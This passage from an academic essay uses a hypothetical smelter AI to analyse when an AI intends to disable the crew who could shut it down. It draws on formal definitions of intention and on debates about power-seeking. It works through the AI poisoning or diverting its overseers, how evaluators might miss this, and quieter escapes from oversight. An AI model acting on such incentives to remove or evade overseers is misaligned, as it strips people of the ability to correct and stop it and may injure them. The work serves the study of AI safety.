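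The remaining case, in which the crew might stop any run and the cool run yields 90, is harder to classify. Disabling the crew benefits the AI, but that benefit doesn't affect its choice, so it doesn't turn up the furnace in order to disable them, or even because doing so will disable them. But the run still leaves the AI without the people who could have stopped whatever it did next.

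## What do formal definitions of intention say about such a harm?

Philosophers mostly test accounts of intention against intuitions about cases, and those accounts leave the last version of the smelter case hard to classify. Computer scientists have looked for definitions exact enough to calculate, from an agent's beliefs and preferences, whether it intended an outcome, but they haven't agreed on one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a consensus an open problem and notes that a well-known textbook described the attempt to define intention formally as "the road to hell". The paper offers its own definition for agents that act step by step under uncertainty.

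*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that best suits dual-role harms. Under this definition, an agent intends the outcomes that gave it reason to choose as it did, including outcomes it wants only as steps towards something else. In one of the paper's examples, a robot that succeeds in fetching coffee also intended to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tried to switch it off on the way.

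### A decision drawn as a diagram

Ward and colleagues use causal influence models. Each is a diagram of a decision, with rules for how each variable depends on the others. Some variables stand for what the agent chooses, some for what it cares about, and the rest for anything else that matters. An arrow from one variable to another means the second depends directly on the first. Factors the diagram doesn't explain, such as the weather, have given probabilities, and a setting specifies the value of each one. Given a setting and the agent's policy (its rule for choosing), the model determines the value of every other variable.

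In the smelter's diagram, the AI chooses how hot to run the furnace. Arrows lead from this choice to the crew's health and to the potential yield, which is the metal the run would make if nobody stopped it. The potential yield affects the final amount of metal directly, while the crew's health affects it through a possible shutdown. The crew's mood is an outside factor, and in 30 per cent of settings it disposes them to stop a run.

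The diagram is useful because we can intervene on its variables. Intervening on a variable means setting it to some value, ignoring the arrows that lead into it, and letting everything that depends on it change accordingly. Putting the crew in respirators during a hot run intervenes on their health. It doesn't change the heat or the potential yield, and it gives the figure of 82 units for a hot run with a healthy crew.

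For questions about intention, the diagram has to show the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an old philosophical example in which a man called Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

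### Giving another plan the same outcome

Ward and colleagues test whether an agent intended an outcome by imagining that a different plan would also have produced it. If this would make the other plan at least as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he wouldn't want to start the fire if he were getting the money anyway. But he didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

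An agent may also act for several reasons, none of which would be enough by itself. In another example, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and she would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. If she were guaranteed one of them without giving, she might still give to get the others. The definition therefore requires a set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make keeping the money just as good, with no smaller part of the set being enough. All three benefits can belong to such a set, but the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, can't because it never affects her preference.

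The formal condition is an inequality. Write π for the policy the agent follows and π̂ for an alternative:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with the outcomes Y fixed, in the settings W, as π would have left them

An agent intends an outcome in a given setting if there are sets Y and W such that Y contains the outcome, W contains the setting, and the inequality holds but would fail if either set were any smaller. Settings matter because an agent can get what it wants by luck. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal doesn't arrive and a submarine wanders into the minefield by itself, the spy didn't intentionally cause that.

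This defines what lawyers call direct intent. A broader notion, indirect intent, also covers side effects that are almost certain, such as the passengers' deaths when someone blows up a plane for the insurance money. By that standard, the smelter AI intends its crew's collapse in every version of the story, and Carlsmith's grid AI intends the blackout in the town it stops supplying. Indirect intent may be the right standard for punishing people, but it can't distinguish recklessness from power-seeking.

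### What the definition repairs

The inequality adapts an idea from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They start with a simple test, on which someone intends an outcome if he wouldn't have acted had his action made no difference to it. The test fails when another Louis plants a bomb where two people, Rufus and Sibella, will have lunch. He wants both of them dead, and either death would be worth the risk of prison to him. If Rufus were wearing a bomb-proof vest, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the test implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead suppose that his action makes no difference to either death, in which case he has no reason to plant the bomb.

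This definition identifies which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values it intends them to have. A surgeon who performs a desperate operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about the best outcome it considers possible.

Ward and colleagues think this addition gives the wrong result. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and wants the user to keep watching. The best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether that happens. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to keep watching when the user is asleep, but not when its addictive recommendations cause the watching. Ward and colleagues fix outcomes only in particular settings and get the opposite result. They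 also prove that whenever an agent intends an outcome under their definition, its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

They keep the older definition's reference set, a chosen set of alternatives that need not include everything the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that this set should normally contain the default action, and sometimes the action society regards as moral.

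### The smelter, case by case

Ward and colleagues don't discuss anything like the smelter, so the results below are a new application of their inequality. In each case the AI runs the furnace hot, the fumes overcome the crew, and the AI expects 100 units of metal.

Suppose first that the crew object only to hot runs, and that the only alternative is a cool run worth 90. If the cool run had the hot run's potential yield of 100, the crew would let it finish, because they object to the fumes rather than the metal, and it would be worth as much as the hot run. If the cool run instead left the crew unconscious and still yielded 90, it would be worth 90, because the crew weren't going to stop it. Fixing the yield alone therefore satisfies the inequality. A set that also included the collapse would satisfy it too but would not be minimal, so the AI does not intend the collapse.

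Now suppose that the crew might stop any run. The risk of a shutdown lowers the cool run's value by 18 units, to 72. Fixing its yield at 100 raises that value only to 82, because a healthy crew might still stop the run. Fixing only the collapse, so that it happens in the cool run, raises the value to 90. Neither change is enough alone, but together they raise the value to 100, so the AI intends the collapse along with the extra yield.

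In the 70 per cent of settings where the crew would have left the furnace alone, their collapse changes nothing, so the minimal set leaves it out. Strictly speaking, the AI intends the collapse only in the 30 per cent where they would have intervened. This sounds odd, since the AI turns up the same furnace without knowing whether the crew would intervene. It makes more sense as a description of the AI's policy, which is to run the furnace hot partly so that the crew can't stop it if they want to.

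| Runs the crew might stop | Alternative to the hot run | Its worth as it stands | With yield fixed at 100 | With the crew overcome | With both | Does the AI intend the collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot runs only | Cool run, yield 75 | 75 | 100 | 75 | 100 | No |
| Hot runs only | Cool run, yield 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 100 | No |
| Any run | Cool run, yield 90 | 72 | 82 | 90 | 100 | Yes, together with the yield |
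| Any run | Cool run, yield 105 | 87 | 82 | 105 | 100 | Yes, by itself |
| Hot runs only | Hot run with free ventilation | 82 | 82 | 100 | 100 | Yes, by itself |

In the first four rows, whether the AI intends the collapse depends on the kind of obstacle, not on whether the benefit of removing it is decisive. The AI doesn't intend the collapse in the second row, where the benefit is decisive, but does in the third, where the benefit doesn't affect its choice. The Counterfactual Test that philosophers use gives the opposite answer in both rows, because it removes the harm from the plan the agent chose, while the inequality adds the harm to the plan the agent rejected. When the crew object only to hot runs, putting them out of action during a cool run doesn't help the AI, however much it helps during a hot one.

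The third row counts the collapse as intended, even though this AI would have run hot if its crew had stayed well. Like Louis with his bomb, the AI has two reasons to act, here the yield and the collapse, and either would have been enough. With the crew protected, it would have run hot for the yield, and if the hot run had yielded only 90, it would have run hot for the collapse. Anyone who agrees that Louis intends both deaths has a reason to say that the AI intends the collapse, and to doubt Markoč's suggestion that an agent doesn't intend a harm if it would have gone ahead without it.

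Short versions of the definition miss this case. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which adopts the definition for its own account of deception, restates it as the practical question of whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed. If the crew's collapse were guaranteed, the AI in the third row would still run hot for the extra 10 units. One would conclude that it didn't intend the collapse, because the short version tests only one outcome at a time.

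### Free ventilation

In the last row, the crew again objects only to hot runs, but the AI can also run the furnace hot and switch on a ventilator that keeps the crew well without reducing the metal output. This is worth 82, the same as a hot run with the crew in respirators. The cool run, worth 90, is still available. If the ventilated run left the crew unconscious anyway, it would be worth 100, the same as the run the AI chose. The collapse therefore satisfies the inequality by itself, and the AI intends it.

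The hot run has the same heat, fumes and yield as in the second row, where the AI didn't intend the collapse, but the alternative to it has changed. A hot run differs from a cool one in both its yield and its effect on the crew, so the yield can explain the AI's preference. A hot run without ventilation differs from a ventilated one only in what happens to the crew. If the AI turns down ventilation, the extra metal from the heat can't explain its choice, because the ventilated furnace is just as hot.

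The AI was never going to choose the ventilated run, which ranks last and is worth less to it than the cool run, but including that option can still settle what the AI intended. An example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner helps show why. Someone can either save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or save George and keep them clean, and he saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends to save George but not to spare his shoes. If we include the option of saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to spare his shoes. We can see this motive only when we compare his choice with the better option. Ventilation is likewise what anyone would expect of a decent operator, which is a good reason to include it in the reference set.

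The result depends on the ventilation using no metal. If it used one unit, guaranteeing the collapse would raise the ventilated run only to 99, so the collapse would no longer be a sufficient reason by itself, and saving metal could be part of the explanation. The result also depends on the AI knowing about the ventilator, since an option missing from its model of the world can't be evidence about its reasons.

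The answers also depend on how one divides the world into variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with the looping trolley. If the diagram has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intends only the hit, but if one variable covers both, he also intends the death. Similarly, suppose the fumes in the smelter make the crew unconscious and scar their lungs. With separate variables, the AI in the third row intends the unconsciousness but not the scarring, because metal production doesn't depend on the scarring. With a single variable for "crew harmed", it intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate when the agent can't imagine one effect without the other, which would hardly be true of an AI that understood fumes well.

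### An incentive without an intention

Ward and colleagues connect intention with the instrumental control incentive, which Tom Everitt and colleagues had defined earlier in causal influence models. An agent has such an incentive to control a variable if its expected utility would change when it kept its best decision but that variable alone took the value it would have had under a different decision.

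In the smelter, this means keeping the furnace hot but giving the crew the health they would have had during a cool run. The expected metal drops from 100 to 82, so the AI has an incentive to control the crew's health, and the drop of 18 equals the removal benefit. The incentive appears in every row of the table, including the two in which the AI doesn't intend the collapse, so a removal benefit is enough for an incentive but not for an intention.

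Both notions require a chain of arrows in the diagram that leads from the agent's decision to the outcome and from there to something the agent cares about. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can't intend an outcome without such a chain. In Carlsmith's grid case, for instance, no chain leads from the suffering in the dark town back to the AI's objective. Ward and colleagues also prove that for any diagram with such a chain, there are some rules and probabilities under which the agent intends the outcome. So a diagram alone can rule out intention but can't establish it. Since intention requires such a chain, designers could act in advance by withholding credit for benefits that reach the agent along it.

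### Double and triple effect in logic

Other researchers have written the philosophers' doctrines directly into logic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a logic with separate symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An action satisfies their version of double effect if it meets four conditions:

- Nothing forbids the action.
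- Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They used an automated theorem prover to test this on two trolley cases. Switching the trolley onto a side track met all four conditions, while pushing a man in front of it failed only the condition about means.

To decide whether a bad effect is a means, their program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in it and checks whether the good effect still follows. Without the man, nothing stops the trolley, so his being hit is a means to saving the others. They describe Kamm's doctrine of triple effect as permitting harm that serves as a means, as long as the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. They say their version of double effect already covers this doctrine through its condition about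 means. Dropping that condition and keeping the ban on intending bad effects would give triple effect. A bystander would then be allowed to turn the trolley onto the looping track, as long as he didn't intend to hit the man.

To apply the test for means to the smelter, we delete every statement about the crew. This removes the rule that they might stop the furnace, and the metal still gets made, so the collapse is not a means, even under the stricter doctrine of double effect. The same will be true of most harms that remove people who are in the way, because such harms are useful only while those people exist. Much depends on how the programmer writes the rules, since a rule for making metal that mentioned the crew would be deleted too. The program also counts an effect as bad only if it has negative utility. An indifferent AI that used its own utilities would assign the collapse a value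 of zero, so there would be no bad effect to examine. If people supplied the utilities instead, the hot run would probably fail the second condition, because a little metal doesn't outweigh a poisoned crew. The logic contains no probabilities, so it can't represent a crew that would intervene three times in ten.

An earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, treats triple effect as a rule about further acts. It permits diverting the trolley onto a loop where a man is already standing, but if the loop is empty, it forbids shoving a man onto it. The program doesn't infer anyone's intentions, because its rules already specify that placing a man on the track counts as intentional killing and that hitting a man who was already there does not.

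Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also must be told the agent's intentions. They argue that utilities alone don't reveal them, since most people would love to win a million dollars but don't intend to, because they don't expect to succeed. They also imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. One of the cars has learned to like killing dogs, and only the other complies with double effect, although both do the same thing. Ward and colleagues can accept the million-dollar point, because they derive intentions from utilities and the agent's beliefs about what each policy would cause.

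*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that many logics of intention still imply too many intentions, because they assume that someone who intends one thing also intends whatever they know to be equivalent to it. The smelter AI knows that its crew will collapse if and only if it runs the furnace hot. Under such a logic, it would intend the collapse simply because it intended the hot run, and the same would be true of every foreseen harm of this kind. A causal diagram avoids this by giving the heat and the collapse separate variables, which can be set independently.

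### Inferring intention from behaviour

Nobody can yet extract a complete causal diagram from a modern AI system, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that uses only the agent's behaviour. An observer guarantees some outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and guaranteeing less would not have caused the change, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always finds the best policy, however the observer changes its world, and if it abandons an alternative only for something strictly better.

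Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had intended to get him medical help.

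In another of their examples, GPT-4 agreed to translate a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. He would now know how to make C-4 whatever the model did, and the model's behaviour changed, so a naive use of the definition implies that it had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, in which case the observers were using the wrong diagram. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it may really have intended to teach him. The researchers do not choose between these explanations, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models use causal models in the way the definition assumes.

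Intention may not require an explicit causal model. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from a legal definition by the philosopher Antony Duff, under which someone intends a result if he wants it, believes that his action might bring it about and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. An agent that learns by trial and error could come close to meeting it if the agent was rewarded for the result and training made the actions that produced it more frequent, although the paper acknowledges that this may stretch the word "belief". A smelter AI trained this way might run the smelter hot because runs with an unconscious crew had produced more metal, without representing why.

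An evaluator could test the smelter AI in a simulation where the crew is guaranteed to be unconscious throughout. If the crew might otherwise stop any run and the cool run yielded 105, the AI would switch to the cool run, and the evaluator would correctly infer that it had intended the collapse. If the cool run yielded 90, the AI would keep the furnace hot for the extra 10 units, and the evaluator would miss the intention unless the test also fixed the yield. Real systems have many more outcomes to combine, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking every combination is infeasible. If ventilation is free, guaranteeing the collapse only makes the ventilated run as good as the unventilated one, so the AI might not change its behavior, depending on how it breaks ties.

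A language model in charge of the furnace could also mislead the evaluator in the way GPT-4 did. Suppose it had never noticed the danger from the fumes. If it then read that the crew were unconscious, it might shut everything down and call an ambulance. Its behaviour would have changed once the crew's collapse was guaranteed, so a naive evaluator would conclude that it had intended to gas them.

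## Would the agent make sure of the harm if it did not happen by itself?

An evaluator could also reverse the test by keeping the crew well and watching whether the AI does anything about it. Suppose the smelter AI has turned up the furnace and can't cool it again until the batch finishes, but a draught carries the fumes away from the control room. The AI could send the fumes back by closing a damper in the flue. This wouldn't add any heat or metal, so an AI that closed the damper would be trying to disable the crew. Kamm would call this an extra push, which she thought her bystander could refuse to give. Whether an agent that maximises expected utility can be like her bystander depends on how heavily its utility function counts the harm against an action.

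### The price of a closed damper

With the furnace hot and the crew well, an indifferent AI expects 82 units of metal. If the crew collapse it expects 100, so it would close the damper at any price below 18 units. The yield of the cool run no longer matters, because it is too late for a cool run. An AI that turned down a cool run worth 75 would therefore pay as much for the push as one that turned down 90, although the benefit was idle at 75 and decisive at 90. (If the AI could still switch to a cool run worth 90, it would pay at most 10, since it could fall back on 90 rather than 82.)

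This makes it much harder to distinguish recklessness from power-seeking. If the benefit was idle, that answers the claim that the AI chose its plan partly because of the harm, but not the claim that it would cause the harm deliberately if it didn't happen by itself. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an indifferent AI whose crew object only to hot runs doesn't intend their collapse when it turns up the furnace. But with the damper, it must also choose between two hot runs that differ only in what happens to the crew. An AI that closes the damper intends the collapse, for the same reason as an AI that refuses free ventilation. The direction of a draught may then be all that determines whether an AI harms its overseers carelessly or gasses them on purpose.

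Omohundro (2008) argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and would acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". His later *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) shortens the argument. If a robot's goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on because it can't play while it is off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the point about dispositions explicit in a passage that Sharadin quotes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It might serve people well for as long as that produced the most decimals, but if it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies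 a book about superintelligence, likewise attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice.

Clark's discount for human override, 18 units in the smelter, measures this incentive. (His preprint has not been peer reviewed.) He derives the incentive from two features that most goals share. They take time to achieve, and the agent won't achieve them if somebody switches it off or changes its goal in the meantime. People who can intervene at any moment therefore lower the expected result, whatever the goal, as long as the agent regards their interventions as pure interference. But Clark adds that this gives the agent an incentive to act only if it has some worthwhile way of reducing the risk. Otherwise, he writes, the discount is "a regret, not a plan". For example, a smelter AI without a damper would get more metal if the crew were unconscious, but it could do nothing to bring that about.

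### An AI that minds the harm

So far the smelter AI has been indifferent to its crew. Suppose instead that it treats the crew's collapse as being as bad as losing 20 units of metal, and that a cool run yields 75 units. A hot run in which the fumes overcome the crew is then worth 100 − 20 = 80. This is still more than 75, so the AI runs the furnace hot, knowing that the crew will collapse.

But this AI doesn't want the fumes to reach the crew. After accounting for the risk of shutdown, it values a hot run at 82 if the crew stays healthy and 80 if the fumes overcome them. If a draught blew the fumes away, it would leave the damper open. If somebody offered free respirators, it would hand them out, and it would give up as much as 2 units to get them. It is still reckless, because it accepts serious injury to several people in exchange for a few units of metal.

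The table shows how the result depends on the harm cost when the crew object only to hot runs. The last column shows how much the AI would give up if it were already committed to a hot run.

| Yield of a cool run | Harm cost | Worth of a hot run, crew overcome | Worth of a hot run, crew protected | Choice if the crew are unprotected | What the AI would pay during a hot run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
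| 75 | 0 | 100 | 82 | Hot | Up to 18 to harm the crew |
| 75 | 10 | 90 | 82 | Hot | Up to 8 to harm the crew |
| 75 | 20 | 80 | 82 | Hot | Up to 2 to protect the crew |
| 75 | 30 | 70 | 82 | Cool | Up to 12 to protect the crew |
| 90 | 5 | 95 | 82 | Hot | Up to 13 to harm the crew |
| 90 | 20 | 80 | 82 | Cool | Up to 2 to protect the crew |

When the cool run yields 75, the AI runs the furnace hot without wanting the harm if its harm cost is at least 18 and below 25. Below 18, the AI wants the harm because the benefit it gets from the harm exceeds the harm cost. At 25 or above, it has no reason to prefer the hot run. When the cool run yields 90, no harm cost leads the AI to run the furnace hot without wanting the harm. It runs cool if its harm cost is at least 10, and it wants the harm if its harm cost is lower.

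This holds for any plan with a dual-role harm. Write H for what the plan is worth if the harm happens, before subtracting the harm cost k. Write U for what the same plan is worth with the people unharmed, and A for the worth of the best alternative, which harms nobody. The removal benefit is H − U. An agent chooses the plan only if

H − k > A

and it wants the harm to happen if

H − k > U

If the benefit is decisive, the agent would have preferred the alternative had the people been safe, so A > U. An agent that chooses the plan therefore has H − k > A > U, so it must want the harm. This holds for any harm cost, because one large enough to stop the agent wanting the harm would also stop it choosing the plan.

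If the benefit is idle, U is greater than A, and H − k falls between them when k is at least H − U and less than H − A. The width of that range is U − A, the margin by which the plan would have beaten the alternative with everyone safe. In the smelter, the range is 82 − 75 = 7 units wide. If the cool run yielded 81, it would be 1 unit wide.

An agent can therefore pursue a goal efficiently, know that a harm would help, and still not want the harm. A reckless agent is willing to bring the harm about if it gives the harm less weight than the removal benefit. An indifferent agent always meets that condition, and so does every agent that chooses a plan whose removal benefit is decisive.

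The proof assumes that the agent cares only about the outcome. An agent might also object to causing harm deliberately, as Kamm's bystander seems to. Suppose the smelter AI counts the harm as a loss of 10 units and has a further aversion, worth 15 units, to hurting people on purpose. It would run the furnace hot and be 8 units better off if the crew collapsed, but it would not adjust the damper to make them collapse. This AI would be less dangerous than an indifferent one, although it would still have no reason to hand out respirators.

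The proof also depends on taking "without the benefit" to mean that the crew stay well. It could instead mean that they collapse but this doesn't help, perhaps because an automatic cut-out would stop the furnace just as often as they would have. For the AI that subtracts 20 for the harm, the hot run would then be worth 82 − 20 = 62, and it would choose the cool run at 75. So this AI relies on the benefit, which makes up for most of the 20. It is in much the same position as Kamm's party hosts. It acts because the harm will be useful, but would still give up some value to prevent it.

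A harm cost can also settle the case that was hardest to classify, in which the crew might stop any run and the cool run yields 90. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an indifferent AI that runs hot intends the collapse together with the extra yield. With a harm cost of 20, the AI still runs hot, since the hot run is worth 80 and the cool run, with the crew on duty, is worth 72. But if the cool run had the hot run's potential yield, it would be worth 82, more than the hot run. The extra yield is therefore enough to explain the choice, and the AI no longer intends the collapse. It stops intending the collapse when the harm cost reaches 18, which is also the point at which it stops being willing to close the damper.

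If the crew might stop any run, an indifferent AI can have reason to disable them even when it runs the furnace cool. Suppose a cool run yields 105 units, a hot run yields 100, and the AI finds a separate way to disable the crew that uses less than 5 units. It would disable them and run cool, because that would leave it with more than 100 units. If the crew objected only to hot runs, an AI running the furnace cool would not give up any units to disable them.

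### What the crew contribute

The calculation so far treats the crew only as a risk, but even an indifferent AI would want them to stay well if they caught enough furnace faults. People in general supply far more, and Clark mentions power, hardware, maintenance, capital and a stable environment. An AI that got rid of humanity would escape the discount for human override but lose all these inputs. If the inputs are worth more to it than escaping the discount, it would be worse off even if removing people took no resources and was certain to work.

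The usefulness of people in general may deter an AI from causing a catastrophe without protecting its overseers. The workers who keep the smelter supplied with electricity and ore are mostly elsewhere, and they will go on supplying it while the crew in the control room lie unconscious. As Clark points out, the operators, laboratories and regulators who can override an AI are a small part of the population it depends on, and it would lose little by locking them out.

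Error correction is different because it comes from the overseers themselves. Besides catching faults, they may help the AI learn about its goal. For instance, a shutdown might reveal that the owners never wanted metal made at that temperature, which would also reduce the removal benefit.

But the AI acts on what it believes about its crew, which may be wrong. Suppose the crew saves 20 units per run, but the AI believes it makes no mistakes. It counts a benefit of 18, closes the damper, and ends up 2 units worse off by its own standard. Clark describes this kind of error as overconfidence rather than a badly specified goal. Even an accurate belief may not protect the crew for long, because a better AI makes fewer mistakes. If the crew came to save only 15 units per run, the removal benefit would be 3, and the AI would again have reason to remove them.

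### What an attempt would cost

The AI would also have to consider that it might try to harm the crew and fail. Suppose closing the damper lowers the AI's payoff by 1 unit, and if the crew notice in time, they stop the furnace and the owners scrap the whole batch. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, closing the damper is worth 100q − 1, while leaving it open is worth 82. The AI would close it only if q were above 0.83.

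Clark's general formula does the same calculation in terms of gains and losses. It takes the probability of success times the discount recovered, and subtracts the cost of the attempt and the probability of provoking an intervention times the extra loss that intervention would bring. For a push that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, this gives

0.8 × 18 − 1 − 0.2 × (100 − 18) = −3

The AI leaves the damper alone, although it would gain 18 units if the crew happened to collapse. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the AI cares about the crew. Its restraint is good evidence that it gives weight to avoiding harm only if it believes that using the damper to make them collapse would take little effort and go unnoticed.

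There may also be easier ways to get the crew out of the room. If the AI could send them to a safety briefing by giving up 3 units, it would give up at most 3 to close the damper. If both options required 3 units, even a small penalty for harm would make it prefer the briefing. The crew's absence is worth 18 units to the AI, but the harm is worth that much only when no easier option would keep them away.

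An AI that chose the briefing would hurt nobody, but it would still be acting to escape oversight. Clark compares removing overseers with accepting oversight, becoming indispensable, and influencing the overseers. He observes that employees and firms face a similar choice and almost never remove their overseers. Instead they lobby, make themselves hard to replace, and withhold useful information. If AI systems follow this pattern, testing only for injured overseers would miss most attempts to weaken oversight.

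### Does the incentive tell us what an AI will do?

Critics of the wider argument about power-seeking think it is too quick an inference from what would be useful to an AI to what the AI will do. The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, help with almost any goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, shares Thorstad's view that an agent needn't pursue everything that would help it. Gallow thinks the phrase "will be incentivised" obscures the difference between benefiting from something and having reason to pursue it. The phrase can mean that an AI would benefit from having something, which is easy to show, or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue it, which depends on the drawbacks, risks and alternatives.

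In the smelter example, the AI would benefit by 18 units if its crew were gone, but closing the damper is rational only if its chance of success is above a certain threshold. For the same reason, Clark makes no claim about which response to oversight an agent will choose.

Gallow also asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires, which he models by drawing them at random from all possible desires. He finds that the agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires, and that give it more choices later. He doesn't find that it is more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that he deals mostly with single decisions, while dangerous behaviour is more likely to arise in a sequence of them. The smelter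 AI has a known goal, so we can't use Gallow's result to predict its behaviour, but the result does limit how far we can generalise from the smelter to agents whose goals we don't know.

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour keeping power. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent moving among states, each with a reward. Being switched off is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on gives it access to many others. More of the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states favour staying on than switching off, because an agent that stays on can reach more states that might have a high reward.

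To challenge this, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents would go there. A defender could answer that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off. But then counting states is little help in predicting whether the agent would avoid being switched off. Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, and we may learn very little about its behavior from how it would act if those rewards were swapped around.

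In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that the idea often fails to predict behaviour, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing its goals. He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The control room is a small case of this kind. An AI whose crew are unconscious can still stop the furnace at any time, so if the crew contribute nothing else, it can do everything it could before and can also finish any run it starts.

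Sharadin objects that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. A man called Brett, for example, is more likely to get almost anything he wants by cooking and eating people than by eating poison. That gives him a reason to eat people rather than poison, which would worry us only if he were going to face that choice. In the same way, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. The danger would come from a reason to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones, and many goals don't provide one. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million.

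The smelter AI still has a reason to close the damper despite this objection. It could leave the damper open, so it isn't forced to choose between two terrible options, and it still gains 18 units by closing it. But this depends on the AI wanting as much metal as possible. If it only had to make 40 units, a hot run would reach the target even if the crew stopped it, and removing them would gain the AI nothing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect developers to have strong reasons to build AI systems with open-ended goals, for which extreme amounts of power would often be more useful than moderate amounts. If they are right, the version with a 40-unit target may be less realistic.

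They also argue that disempowering people would be easy, and therefore low-cost, for a sufficiently superior AI. Gallow anticipates this reply and answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that costs will be low means assuming something about the agent's desires. Each side seems right about part of the calculation. Greater ability makes the damper easier to close and the crew less likely to notice, but it doesn't by itself reduce the harm cost, which depends on what the AI cares about.

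Thorstad describes two ways in which an AI's concern for people could be too weak. It might give their disempowerment far too little weight, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might care about people but value its other goals so highly that they outweigh this concern, which he calls rapid swamping. Swamping is easy to reproduce in the smelter example. If the plant were ten times as large, with the same crew, the removal benefit would be 180 units, and the AI that weighs the harm at 20 units would give up as much as 160 units to remove people it would have protected at the plant's original size.

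Thorstad sees little reason to expect failures as severe as these. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours. This shows that the model could recognise a harm that should rule out a plan, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would weigh a less obvious harm while carrying out a task.

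Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that fairly weak concern might prevent the worst outcomes. They note that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, perhaps because it places at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. But modest concern may protect large populations better than it protects overseers, because overseers are few. Clark considers an AI whose goal is the total welfare of a population, with everyone counted equally. In his main case the AI manipulates its overseers, but he applies the same reasoning to disabling them, which can reduce the total by at most the overseers' own share.

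He assumes that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people work at frontier laboratories and their regulators. Concern for their welfare would then deter the AI from disabling them only if it gained less than about 2.5 millionths of its goal by doing so. In a town of 10,000 people with 200 overseers, the same concern would deter it if the gain were below 2 per cent. These figures depend on the AI adding up welfare across people, and an AI that treated harming even one overseer as forbidden would not make the calculation. Even so, the figures suggest that an AI could be sincerely benevolent and yet be deterred very little by harm to its overseers.

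In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that a rational agent need not try to preserve its goals. This further criticism would matter if the crew wanted to rewrite the AI's goal, but it doesn't affect the smelter example because they only stop the furnace.

### Doubling the chance of a shutdown

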